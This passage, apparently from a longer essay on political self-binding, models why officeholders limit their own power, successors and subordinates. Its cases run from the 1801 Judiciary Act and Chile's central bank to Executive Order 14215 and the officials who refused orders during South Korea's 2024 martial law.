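The term for protection against opponents cancels out because both rules provide the same protection. That term represents the insurance motive, the wish to limit an office because an opponent may soon hold it. Political scientists often use this motive to explain why politicians tolerate independent courts. It gives the maker a reason to want some rule, but no reason to choose the general rule over the one that exempts the maker. So when the two rules are equally durable, insurance alone never explains self-binding. Fear of risk doesn't explain it either, because the exempting rule is at least as good for the maker whoever wins, unless trust is worth something.

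Let *c* and *L* both be 10 and *g* be 1. The table compares a maker who is likely to stay in office (*p* = 0.8) with one who is likely to lose it (*p* = 0.3). In the first two rows, both rules are certain to survive. In the last two, the general rule has a 0.9 chance of surviving and the exempting rule has a 0.3 chance.

| Chance of later office | Survival of general / exempting rule | Value of general rule | Value of exempting rule |
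|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 / 1 | 1 − 8 + 2 = −5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1 / 1 | 1 − 3 + 7 = 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1 − 8 + 1.8 = −5.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1 − 3 + 6.3 = 4.3 | 2.1 |

When both rules are sure to survive, both makers prefer the exempting rule, though the one likely to lose office still prefers the general rule to no rule. With these numbers, a maker prefers the general rule only if *p* is below 0.1, and a maker with so little chance of returning to office gives up almost nothing by signing it. For a president who cannot run again, *p* is zero, so the general rule is worth 11 and the exempting rule 10. That president gains trust from a limit that will bind only other people. If trust were worth more, or the limit were less of a burden, makers with a real chance of staying in office would accept the general rule too. Evidence from governments that bound themselves helps show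 how large *g* can be.

The model may also explain why makers like delayed starts. The maker is certain to be in office for the rest of the current term, so a general rule that starts now costs *c* during that time and provides no insurance. Vermeule notes that lawmakers who heavily discount the future will rationally choose rules that suit their short-term interests. For them, the cost in the current term could outweigh everything that comes later.

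### When an exemption makes a rule fragile

In the last row of the table, the maker who is likely to lose office now prefers the general rule, by 4.3 to 2.1, because an opponent is much less likely to leave the exempting rule in place. The maker who is likely to stay in office still prefers the exemption. With these survival chances, the two rules are worth the same when *p* is about 0.44, and the maker prefers the general rule when *p* is lower.

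This result does not require trust. Even if *g* were zero, the general rule would still win at *p* = 0.3, by 3.3 to 2.1. Insurance can therefore lead an officeholder to accept a limit, but only because the exemption would make the insurance less reliable.

There are reasons to expect such a difference, though the values 0.9 and 0.3 are only illustrative. One is that it is awkward to write an exemption that spares the rule's maker and still restricts opponents. The minister's power to sign for facial recognition would pass to the next minister, so it does not protect against that minister. To restrict only the opponent, the rule has to pick out a person, a party or a period, and judges may object. Some American state constitutions prohibit laws that confer special benefits on particular people. Federal courts are less strict. The federal constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are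 laws that punish named people without trial, does not cover favours, although Vermeule notes that a narrow benefit can always be challenged under the equal protection requirement. Courts sometimes accept even a law that burdens one person. In a decision Vermeule calls dubious, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that covered only former President Nixon's papers because he was a "legitimate class of one".

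Another reason is that an opponent who takes office has to decide whether to keep the rule. *When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) presents a formal model in which competing parties support an independent court because it lets them enforce restraint on each other. The arrangement lasts only if the competition is close enough, the court's doctrine is moderate enough, and the parties are risk-averse and forward-looking enough. An opponent who expects to lose office again has a similar reason to keep a general rule, but much less reason to keep one that will stop applying as soon as the other side returns.

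These arguments concern the difference between the two survival chances, so making a rule harder to repeal does not necessarily help. If entrenchment raised the exempting rule's chance of survival to 0.9, that rule would be worth 6.3 at *p* = 0.3, and the maker would prefer it again. A two-thirds requirement is therefore not in itself a sign of self-restraint, and it may even remove the maker's reason for accepting the limit.

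Sánchez-Cuenca observes that the conditions that make a commitment hard to break usually make it hard to adopt too. The main exception is a rule that a simple majority can pass but only a larger majority can repeal, as with many constitutions and the invented rule on facial recognition.

A general rule may not survive either. Vermeule doubts that Republican senators judging a Democratic president will hold back in the hope that Democrats will later do the same for a Republican, because later senators can always find some difference between the cases. Restraint would then be "unilateral disarmament". If both rules had only a 0.3 chance of surviving, the general rule would be worth 0.1 at *p* = 0.3, hardly better than no rule, and the exempting rule would be worth 2.1.

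### What the model leaves out

The model treats obedience to a rule as a cost, so it leaves out the rule-maker's conscience. A minister who thought it wrong to scan protesters, and feared giving in during a crisis, might welcome the general rule as Ulysses welcomed the ropes. For that minister, *c* could be negative, and the general rule would be better than the exempting one even with no gain in trust.

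The calculation also omits public pressure. An officeholder who writes a personal exemption may lose votes for it. If that penalty is *e* and the two rules are equally durable, the maker prefers the general rule when *g* + *e* is greater than *pc*. In the example, *e* would have to exceed 2 for the maker who is likely to lose office and 7 for the one who is likely to keep it, so the same public anger might change only the first maker's choice.

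Voters or courts might go further and refuse exemptions altogether, so the maker must choose between a general rule and none. Insurance is then reason enough to accept a limit on oneself. With both survival chances at 1, the general rule is better than none whenever *p* is below 0.55. A more confident officeholder will prefer no rule, and refusing exemptions will then leave the opposition's future governments unrestricted too. Madison relied on this kind of refusal. He expected above all the vigilance of the American people to stop the House from making laws in its own favour, and warned that a people who tolerated a law that did not bind the legislature would be ready to "tolerate any thing but liberty".

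The model also treats *p* as fixed, although the power in question may affect it. A minister who can identify everyone at the opposition's rallies may be harder to vote out, and more capable state AI could increase that advantage. Such a minister loses more than *c* under the general rule, because obeying it also lowers the chance of staying in office.

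## Binding successors

The insurance motive grows stronger as an officeholder's prospects get worse. Officeholders who expect to lose have a reason to restrict powers they used freely while they felt safe, and the timing is often the best clue to their motive. A minister who has run a surveillance programme for ten years and proposes to curb it a month before a hopeless election probably wants to limit what the next minister can do.

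The American Federalists did something like this after President John Adams and his party lost the elections of 1800. In February 1801 the outgoing Congress passed a Judiciary Act that created sixteen new circuit judgeships, and Adams filled them in his last weeks, mostly with Federalists. The act cut the Supreme Court from six seats to five at the next vacancy, which would have denied the incoming president, Thomas Jefferson, an appointment. Adams had also made his secretary of state, John Marshall, chief justice.

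Modern officials can bind their successors more quietly, by delegating power. The law gives many powers to the political appointees who run American agencies, and they can pass those powers down to career civil servants, over whom they have limited control. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou collected data on these transfers and measured the ideological distance between the two groups. Appointees were more willing to delegate when the civil servants shared their views, especially in the last months before the other party took over. Because delegation depended on who would receive the power and who would take office next, it seems appointees were not just finishing pending work before they left.

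### Agencies built against future opponents

The political scientist Terry Moe gave the fullest account of how this motive shapes government in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) and *The Politics of Structural Choice* (1990). He starts from the fact that nobody owns public authority. The owners of a firm can design it to work well because they will still control it next year, but a group that wins a new agency may lose control of it to its opponents at the next election.

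Suppose environmental groups win a law on river pollution. They could create an agency and let its head set the limits, which would probably work best while an ally held the post. But a hostile head could use that discretion to do nothing. So the groups write numerical limits and deadlines into the statute, give the agency a board whose members serve long, overlapping terms, and staff it with professionals who believe in its purpose. They also restrict the president's control over it. These protections make the agency harder to sabotage, but also harder for its founders to direct. If a better way of measuring pollution is developed, the agency may have to keep using the old one.

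The winners seldom get everything they want, because their opponents usually have enough votes to demand concessions. Opponents ask for a structure that will slow the agency down, such as extra hearings and appeals. The president wants an agency that fits the administration's priorities. Moe concludes that each agency begins as "a unique structural reflection of its own politics". Opponents then keep looking for openings to impose their own controls, and the winners have to keep defending their gains.

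The danger that Moe's founders fear is real. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis found that 62 per cent of the American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents gained power. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, he argues that agencies insulated from the president last longer than others. This fits Moe's theory but doesn't prove that insulation causes survival, because founders with strong support may be able both to insulate an agency and to protect it later.

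### Leaving a debt

A government can also restrict its successor without writing any rule. If it borrows, the next government has to repay the debt and has less money for its own plans.

In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini modelled two parties that disagree about what to spend money on. In a simplified version, one party cares only about defence and the other only about schools. Revenue is 100 in each of two years, interest is zero, and whoever governs in the second year must repay any debt. The defence party governs in the first year and has a chance *p* of still being in office in the second. If it borrows *b*, it spends 100 + *b* on defence in the first year. That leaves 100 − *b* for the second year, which will go to defence only if the party is still in office.

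Suppose that an extra pound for defence is worth less the more the party already spends, in inverse proportion. The party then borrows until a pound is worth as much this year as it can expect it to be worth next year:

1/(100 + *b*) = *p*/(100 − *b*), which gives *b* = 100(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*).

A party borrows nothing if it is certain to stay in office, about 33 if it has an even chance of staying, and 60 if it has a one in four chance. In the last case, the second-year government has only 40 to spend. Most of the expected cut in spending falls on schools, which the defence party does not value. The schools party would do the same if their positions were reversed.

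Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit*, studied a thrifty government that expects a free-spending one to replace it. Taxes do more harm per pound as they rise, so a government will stop raising them at some point, say when they bring in 120. With no inherited debt, the successor spends 120. If it inherits a debt of 15, it spends 105, which is closer to what the thrifty government would like. Leaving this debt makes taxes too low now and too high later, but a "stubborn" conservative cares enough about the level of spending to accept that.

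The two models differ on what a free-spending government will do when it expects to lose. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, any party that expects to lose will borrow more. In Persson and Svensson's, a free-spending government that expects a thrifty successor should leave a surplus, to encourage it to spend. Per Pettersson-Lidbom (2001) tested this on Swedish local governments in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*. Right-wing governments ran up more debt when they were more likely to lose, and left-wing governments ran up less, as Persson and Svensson predict. However, this evidence comes from municipalities in a single country, and national governments borrow for many other reasons.

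Debt can restrict successors more effectively than a statute. A new government can quickly repeal a law, but if it refuses to pay its lenders, it will find it expensive to borrow again. Debt can also trap the borrower. Borrowing 60 is a sensible bet for the defence party when it expects to lose, but if it then wins, it has only 40 left to spend on defence.

### Why states gave their governors an item veto

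An item veto lets a governor strike single spending items from a budget without rejecting all of it. In most American states, the legislature must propose it as a constitutional amendment, and the voters then approve it. Forty-three states have adopted it, so many legislative majorities have given up some of their control over spending. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation*, asked why they would do this.

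He tested four explanations. Fiscal conservatives might adopt the veto whenever they are in control, because they prefer smaller budgets. Legislatures of any kind might adopt it after a surge in spending. Conservatives might adopt it only when they expect to be out of power most of the time, so that it restrains the bigger spenders who follow them. Either party might adopt it if it expects to lose the legislature but keep the governorship.

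His data cover state legislatures from 1865 to 1994. Each state counts once per legislature until it adopts the veto, then drops out. Because Republican legislatures spent more than Democratic ones in the early decades, he treats Democrats as the conservatives up to 1912 and Republicans as the conservatives afterwards. He measures a party's expectations by the share of the previous three legislatures in which it held both houses.

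Only the third explanation survived. Conservative control did not by itself make adoption more likely, nor did a rise in spending, and the governor's party made no clear difference. What mattered was conservative control combined with a weak record. The estimated chance that a legislature adopts the veto, when one side has the seats to propose it, varies as follows:

| Record of the party in control | Conservatives | Liberals |
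|---|---|---|
| Weak | 6% | 1% |
| Average | 3% | 1% |
| Strong | 2% | 2% |

This support is modest. The key result has a p-value of 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test it would be about 0.11. Many states also adopted the veto as part of a new constitution, where it may have been one item in a larger bargain, but de Figueiredo found the same pattern after excluding those states.

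The item veto restricts its makers too. A state constitution could hardly let a governor strike items only from the other party's budgets, so conservatives who wanted protection had to accept the same veto over their own spending. This corresponds to the case in the decision model where the maker must choose between a general rule and no rule, and there too the model predicts that makers with poor prospects will choose the rule.

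The conservatives may not have given up much. Holtz-Eakin (1988), in *The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets*, found that the veto did not change the size of state budgets in the long run, and that its short-run effect depended on the political setting. Brown (2012), in *Item Veto's Sting*, describes the view that the veto has little effect as the common wisdom among political scientists, though he questions it. If the common wisdom is right, the conservatives gave up little and gained little protection. Later budget data can't show their motive, because that depends on what they expected the veto to do.

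### Courts as insurance

The insurance motive is best known as an explanation for independent courts. J. Mark Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, compared the United States with Japan. Both held regular elections, but American parties took turns in office, while Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993. Ramseyer argued that the Japanese party could influence judges through postings and promotions and had little reason to stop, because it expected to go on winning. American politicians, he argued, left federal judges alone because each party would eventually need protection from the other. This explanation requires politicians to expect that elections will continue and that they will lose some of them, because otherwise they have no use for a court that protects losers.

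In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg extended the argument to the writing of constitutions. He argued that drafters want a stronger court when they are less sure of winning the first elections. In South Korea, several evenly matched leaders negotiated the 1987 constitution and created a powerful constitutional court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated the transition, the court started with much less power, and Mongolia fell in between. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, but Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg's *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014) examined 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. It found that domestic electoral politics explained the adoption of constitutional review better than the spread of international norms or the needs of federal states.

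Other tests have found that courts can be less independent where politics is more competitive. Maria Popova's *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence* (2010) compared how courts in Russia and Ukraine handled disputes over the registration of candidates for parliament. On the insurance theory, Ukraine's courts should have been more independent because its elections were more competitive, but Popova found that politics influenced them more. She argues that a government in danger of losing has the most to gain from a friendly judge now, for example one who will disqualify a rival. Aylin Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) found that competition went with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent ones in developing democracies.

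These findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Ginsburg and Versteeg studied whether a country's constitution gives judges the power to strike down laws, and Popova studied whether politicians let judges decide freely. A government can grant the power on paper to protect itself after it leaves office, and still pressure judges while it governs. If that is right, fear of losing explains the rules a government leaves behind better than it explains how the government behaves in office.

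### Chile's central bank

General Augusto Pinochet's military government had controlled Chile's central bank since 1973. In October 1988 Pinochet lost a plebiscite on whether to stay in power, so Chile was to hold a free presidential election in December 1989. Two months before the election, his government passed a law that made the bank autonomous and gave its five board members ten-year terms, so that the new president could not simply replace them.

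Delia Boylan argues that the timing was deliberate. In *Holding Democracy Hostage* (1998), she predicts that authoritarian elites will create an autonomous central bank when they fear populist policies and know their regime is about to end. The bank then keeps later governments close to the elites' preferred economic policy and takes an important decision away from voters. She compares Chile with Mexico, which reformed its central bank in 1993, when the ruling party was losing ground but nobody knew when or whether it would fall. In *Defusing Democracy* (2001), she argues that the more imminent threat in Chile produced the more autonomous bank.

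The law also had a public-spirited justification. Country Studies' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy* describes a wide debate in Chile in the late 1980s about how to keep monetary policy away from partisan politicians with short horizons. Economists in many democracies have made the same case. But such politicians were not the only danger to sound money, and the argument applied equally in 1980, when the bank took its orders from the generals. Boylan's account explains why the generals acted on it in 1989. Two cases are too few to rule out other explanations, and Mexico's government in 1993 also wanted to reassure foreign investors.

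### Sparing the sitting president

The Chilean law took effect as its makers were leaving office. Lawmakers who are staying for a while can get a similar result by exempting whoever holds the office when the law passes.

The Twenty-second Amendment to the American constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Estella, in *Law as Credibility*, traces it to the Republicans' reaction to Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat who won four presidential elections. A Republican Congress proposed it in 1947, and it took effect in 1951. The limit does not apply to "any person holding the office of president" when Congress proposed it, which exempted Harry Truman.

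Truman did not write this exemption. A president has no formal role in amending the constitution, and his Republican opponents controlled Congress. The exemption probably helped them by making the amendment look less like an attack on Truman and more like a rule about the office. Truman could legally have run again in 1952, but he dropped out after losing an early primary. The Republicans had wanted to prevent another Roosevelt, but the first president the amendment actually kept from running was Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican who was still popular in 1960.

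A 2025 Senate bill spared the sitting president more deliberately. Republican Senator Josh Hawley wanted to stop members of Congress, the president and the vice president from trading stocks, because they can profit from what they learn in office. They would also have to sell the stocks they already owned, but only from the start of their next term. That would come within two years for House members and within six for senators, but never for President Donald Trump, because the Twenty-second Amendment prevents him from being elected again. The next president would have to sell on taking office.

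Hawley said the bill would start with the next term because colleagues had reported doubts in the White House and he did not want it to be "dead on arrival", according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. He said starting then "effectively means that President Trump is excluded". After Trump attacked the bill anyway, Hawley told him that it "explicitly exempts you and all your assets", according to CBS News.

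The text of the U.S. Senate's *Halting Ownership and Non-Ethical Stock Transactions (HONEST) Act* does not go that far. It covers the president and bans him, along with the others it lists, from buying stocks from the day it becomes law. Ninety days later it also bans them from selling, apart from the sales it requires. The president is exempt only from those required sales, probably the most expensive duty in the bill, so Trump could have kept his shares but could no longer have traded them. The committee voted down an amendment to exempt the president altogether, Lincoln Daily News' *Josh Hawley says he had 'good chat' with Trump after dustup* reports.

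The committee approved the bill in July 2025, but by the end of September 2026 the full Senate had not taken it up. In July 2026 the House passed a weaker bill, the Stop Insider Trading Act, by 232 votes to 198. It would stop members of Congress from buying stocks but let them keep or sell those they already owned, and it did not cover the president. *The Republican-controlled House just passed a stock trading bill* (Cappelletti, 2026) notes that Trump had disclosed more than 3,600 trades in the first three months of 2026. Roll Call's *Lawmakers' stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reports that the House bill got 53 votes in the Senate on 30 September, seven fewer than it needed. Democrats objected to an unrelated requirement that voters show photo identification.

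In November the Republicans lost their House majority. ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026) reported on 4 December that they planned a vote the following week on a version that covers the president, the vice president and the Supreme Court. They had dropped a narrower bill days earlier because some of their own members agreed with Democrats that it was too weak.

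The insurance motive explains this last change poorly. The Republicans were losing the House, but they would hold the presidency until January 2029, so a limit on presidents would bind their own first. Public pressure explains it better, since more than half of midterm voters had called government corruption crucial to their vote. If the wider bill took effect only at the next presidential term, it too would be a limit on successors.

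### Can a legislature tie the hands of the next one?

The obvious objection to the idea that officeholders bind their successors is that successors can repeal an ordinary law. In March 1802 the new Congress, controlled by Jefferson's party, repealed the Federalists' Judiciary Act, and the sixteen Federalist circuit judges lost their posts.

Lawyers have long treated a legislature's inability to bind its successors as a principle as well as a fact. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that acts of parliament cannot limit the power of later parliaments. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted a version of the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but the case also showed its limits. Georgia legislators who had taken bribes sold a vast area of land, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Marshall's court held that Georgia could not take the land back from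 people who had since bought it in good faith. A later legislature could repeal the law, but it could not undo rights already acquired under it.

In *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenge the principle that a legislature may not bind its successors. They argue that there is no good reason to forbid Congress from passing a statute that only a two-thirds vote can repeal. Legislatures already restrict their successors when they borrow, sign contracts or build dams, and this is generally accepted as legitimate. An entrenched statute could also be useful, for example if investors would build a power station only under a promise that the next Congress could not easily break.

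John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky (2003) replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* that entrenching ordinary laws conflicts with the constitution and with majority rule. Elster's early view that no generation has a right to bind its successors supports their position. The comparison with dams and debts holds in part, but a dam uses up money or land as a by-product of serving another purpose, while the only effect of entrenching a law is to stop a later majority from repealing it. Entrenchment would also appeal most to majorities that voters had just rejected, since a party that had lost an election could use its last weeks in office to protect its whole programme from repeal by the winners.

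The argument may matter less in practice than it seems to. Unless the two-thirds requirement is entrenched, it is as fictitious as the one Elster found in Poland. Even if it is entrenched, a court must be willing to enforce it against the current majority.

### What lasts

Adams restricted his successors more by appointing Marshall than through the Judiciary Act. Marshall outlasted the act by decades. The constitution gave judges their posts for life, and he stayed until his death in 1835, shaping American law in ways that Jefferson disliked. That protection was older than the quarrel between the parties, and Jefferson's side had no easy way around it.

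Limits seem to last when someone with power of their own benefits from them. No state that adopted the item veto, for example, has ever repealed it. De Figueiredo argues that governors will fight hard to keep the power, and that voters, who would have to approve a repeal, usually favour restraints on spending. Lenders similarly defend debt obligations. The Federalists' circuit judges, by contrast, had only their own party to defend them, and it had just lost the election.

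Chile's departing government protected its central bank law more carefully. Its constitution required four-sevenths of each chamber to change the law. It also gave nine Senate seats to appointed members, which left the new government's coalition without a majority there even though it had won most of the elected seats. The right could therefore block any change for as long as it supported the law.

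An officeholder who expects to lose, entrenches such a limit and then wins is also bound by it, as the defence party is by its own debt. If the limit is weak enough for the maker to lift after winning, an opponent who wins can usually lift it too. Few governments can write a limit that only their allies can lift, so most have to choose between one that may trap them and one that their opponents may remove.

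Chile abolished its appointed senators in 2005, but later governments kept the central bank autonomous. By then inflation had fallen from more than 25 per cent in 1990 to a few per cent a year, and the centre-left coalition that inherited the central bank law had governed under it for fifteen years. The politicians it was meant to restrain had come to find it useful, much as Elster thought a later generation could value an upper house for reasons its founders did not share.

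## Binding subordinates

An officeholder's own staff are the easiest people to bind because they can't repeal a rule they dislike, as successors usually can. Governments routinely bind staff with manuals, reporting duties and inspections, and many of these rules tell officials to follow the law. Such a rule may limit the person at the top or strengthen that person's control over everyone below.

Suppose a finance minister wants a tax inspector to drop the audit of a friend's company. An inspector with a duty to refuse unlawful orders must continue the audit, and the minister may not punish the inspector for it. An inspector with a duty to conform must apply the law exactly as the ministry explains it, so the minister can issue a notice that companies of this type need no audit, and the inspector has to close the file. The duty to refuse takes a power away from the minister, while the duty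 to conform gives the minister closer control of every inspector in the country.

A staff code could express either duty in the same sentence, such as "officials must act within the law at all times". The difference matters only when the minister and the inspector disagree about what the law requires, because the inspector's duty then depends on whose reading counts. Spinoza's ministers could refuse the king because their own reading of the law counted.

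### Controlling people out of sight

A minister cannot do all the ministry's work or watch the people who do it. These subordinates know more about each case than the minister does, and may want something different. Social scientists call this the problem of delegation, or the principal-agent problem.

Suppose the ministry has 500 inspectors who each settle 200 cases a year, or 100,000 in total. If the minister's office can review ten cases on each of 250 working days, it will see 2,500, or 2.5 per cent. The office may learn little even from those reviews, because if inspectors can settle cases as they think best, a low tax bill might result from a bribe or an honest judgement.

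Rules help because they define a proper assessment, so departures stand out. Records let the chief examine a case long after the inspector has closed it, and audits leave inspectors unsure which cases the chief will pick. If the office reviews one case in forty, an inspector who takes a £1,000 bribe and risks a job worth £50,000 faces an expected loss of £1,250, which is enough to deter someone who cares only about money. Deterring a £2,000 bribe would require reviewing more than 4 per cent of cases.

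The same system will enforce almost any instruction. If the minister tells inspectors to be gentle with the governing party's donors and hard on opposition newspapers, the minister can see from the records which inspectors have not complied.

### The case for tight control

Much everyday abuse of public power comes from the lower ranks, such as the police officer who wants a bribe or the clerk who loses the files of people he dislikes. Supervision from above can reduce it. Benjamin Olken tested this on village road projects in Indonesia (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007). The usual chance of a government audit was about 4 per cent, but in randomly chosen villages officials learned in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers then took samples from the finished roads to estimate their real cost. Guaranteed audits cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points,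 while efforts to involve more villagers in oversight had little effect on average.

Obedience can also protect people from local officials. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a Little Rock high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Dwight Eisenhower put the Guard under federal command and sent in army paratroopers. Soldiers, including some from the Guard, then protected the students as they went to class. Changing the Guard's commander was enough to change what it did, and in this case the new commander was enforcing a court order.

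Another argument for binding subordinates is democratic. Voters elect a president or a parliament but not the officials who carry out policy, so if those officials can quietly ignore a policy they dislike, the election has decided less than voters thought. In a January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump complained of career employees who had resisted and undermined their leaders' directives. In June 2026 he moved about 8,000 senior posts that influence policy into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, whose holders the government can dismiss at will. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that hiring will remain non-partisan and that dismissals will take no account of political affiliation.

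This argument is strong for ordinary policy, such as how much to spend on roads or which industries to regulate first, but it depends on the leader having to answer to voters, legislators and judges later. An order to obstruct an election or shut down a parliament undermines that accountability, so officials who obey it cannot use the leader's accountability as a defense.

### Executive Order 14215

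Trump addressed who interprets the law in Executive Order 14215 of February 2025. According to its text in the Federal Register (2025), subordinate officers help because no president could do all the executive business alone, and they remain under the president's supervision and control. Trump ordered independent regulatory agencies, the kind of insulated body whose origins Terry Moe explained, to send their significant regulations to the White House for review before publishing them. He also told his budget director to review their spending against his priorities. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

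Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Unless either of them authorises it, employees may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States, for example in a regulation or in court.

A government needs some way to give its departments a common reading of the law, because a company would not know what to do if two departments told it opposite things about the same statute. Attorneys general had been giving departments authoritative legal advice since long before 2025. Courts can still reject the president's reading, and the order requires officials to apply it consistently with existing law. But section 7 also settles disputes about the president's own powers in the president's favour, at least until a case reaches a judge. It restricts subordinates, and the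 president can release them. Inside the executive branch, this puts the president close to the position of Hobbes's sovereign, who appoints the law's interpreters.

Whether a minister's legal opinions control the police can matter a great deal. Under the invented rule on facial recognition at a "public gathering", a minister with that control could declare that a march without a permit is a riot and not a public gathering. The national police would then scan the marchers without asking a judge, and a court might not correct the minister until months later.

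Section 7 coexists with legal protection for employees who refuse to break the law. Timothy Rainey, a State Department employee, would not order a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he thought doing so would break a procurement regulation. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in his case that the law protected only people who refused to violate a statute. Congress then passed the Follow the Rules Act, which Trump signed in 2017, extending the protection to people who refuse to violate a rule or regulation. Joshua Gotbaum and Sean O'Keefe (2026) explain in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* that the act prohibits firing, demoting or sanctioning such employees, and that few employees know these protections exist.

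An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so an employee today works under both. If the attorney general has declared an order lawful, an employee who refuses it has to hope that a tribunal will eventually disagree, and may be out of work until it does. The 8,000 officials in Schedule Policy/Career are probably worse off. The statute does not cover posts that a president has taken out of the ordinary civil service because they involve making policy, so these officials will depend largely on the protection their own agencies offer.

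### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, after a long conflict with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. The Assembly has the constitutional right to demand that a president lift martial law. How long martial law lasted therefore depended on whether enough members could get inside to vote.

*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the Constitutional Court's 2025 verdict removing Yoon from office, describes how he tried to stop them. He had the defence minister send troops, who landed by helicopter and broke windows to enter the main building. He called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade. Some members climbed over a wall, and others never got in. Yoon also told the head of the special forces to break down the doors and drag people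 out.

Yoomin Won's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025) describes several officers who refused or stalled. The helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, delaying them by 40 minutes, because procedure required a reason for the flight and his superiors would not give him a clear one. This procedure let him refuse without having to assess martial law itself.

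Other refusals did depend on legal judgments. When the head of military counterintelligence ordered his troops to seize the National Election Commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that the seizure would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. The legal director of the army's 1st Corps also advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, and the corps did not send troops.

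At Seoul police headquarters, the legal advice was the opposite. According to testimony reported in Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*, officers were arguing over the martial law decree, which banned political activity, when a deputy chief with legal training said that such a decree has legal effect in an emergency. The head of the Seoul police then insisted they follow it. Both he and the army lawyers could say they were following the law.

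It is less clear whether Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, obeyed or refused. Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee* reports that he told legislators a week later that, after Yoon's call, he had asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting the power. He said they told him no and he agreed with them. The Korea Times (2024) likewise reported that he halted the troops' entry after field commanders said they could not proceed. But in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, a brigade commander recalls that shortly before one o'clock Kwak passed on the president's order to drag the legislators out and to cut the electricity if necessary.

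At 01:02 the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, and the troops withdrew soon afterwards. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* goes further and says commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe. That is plausible, but citizens and members also barricaded the doors, and the helicopters' 40-minute delay mattered because the Assembly had the legal authority to demand an end to martial law.

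Refusal also did not prevent the declaration, the blockade or the entry into the building. Troops entered the Election Commission, where they took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems. An earlier operation met no effective resistance. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years for ordering drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Those flights were criminal largely because of their purpose, which a drone crew could hardly have seen from its own part of the mission.

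### The price of refusing and of obeying

An official who receives such an order has to guess who will win. If Yoon had succeeded, the officers who stalled would probably have faced courts martial. After he failed, the courts punished those who had helped him. Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026 and has appealed. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the same court sentenced the national police chief to 12 years and the head of the Seoul police to 10. The court acquitted two other defendants because prosecutors had not proved that the two recognised and shared the unconstitutional purpose. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that five military commanders received between 9 and 18 years in September 2026, with Kwak receiving the shortest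 sentence.

Partial refusal is a weak defence. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, whose superior had ordered him to remove members from the Assembly, told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, and an October 2025 article by Won counts him among the night's hidden heroes. One special counsel declined to prosecute him, regarding his conduct as passive or as a refusal, but a second indicted him in August 2026 for playing an important role in the insurrection. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, prosecutors stress that Cho sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not withdraw them immediately after the order to remove members. His lawyers answer that he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and kept the troops at the bridge to avoid a confrontation. His trial opened in November, according to Park Min-kyung (2026) of Newspim, a Korean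 news agency.

A clear legal duty to refuse would remove some of this guesswork. South Korean soldiers must by law obey their superiors' official orders. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, reports that the defence ministry is considering letting soldiers first object to an order, so that someone can assess its legality, and in certain cases refuse it. The government has proposed a similar right for civil servants, who have had a legal duty of obedience since 1949, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse*. Such a law would limit the orders of the present government as well as later ones.

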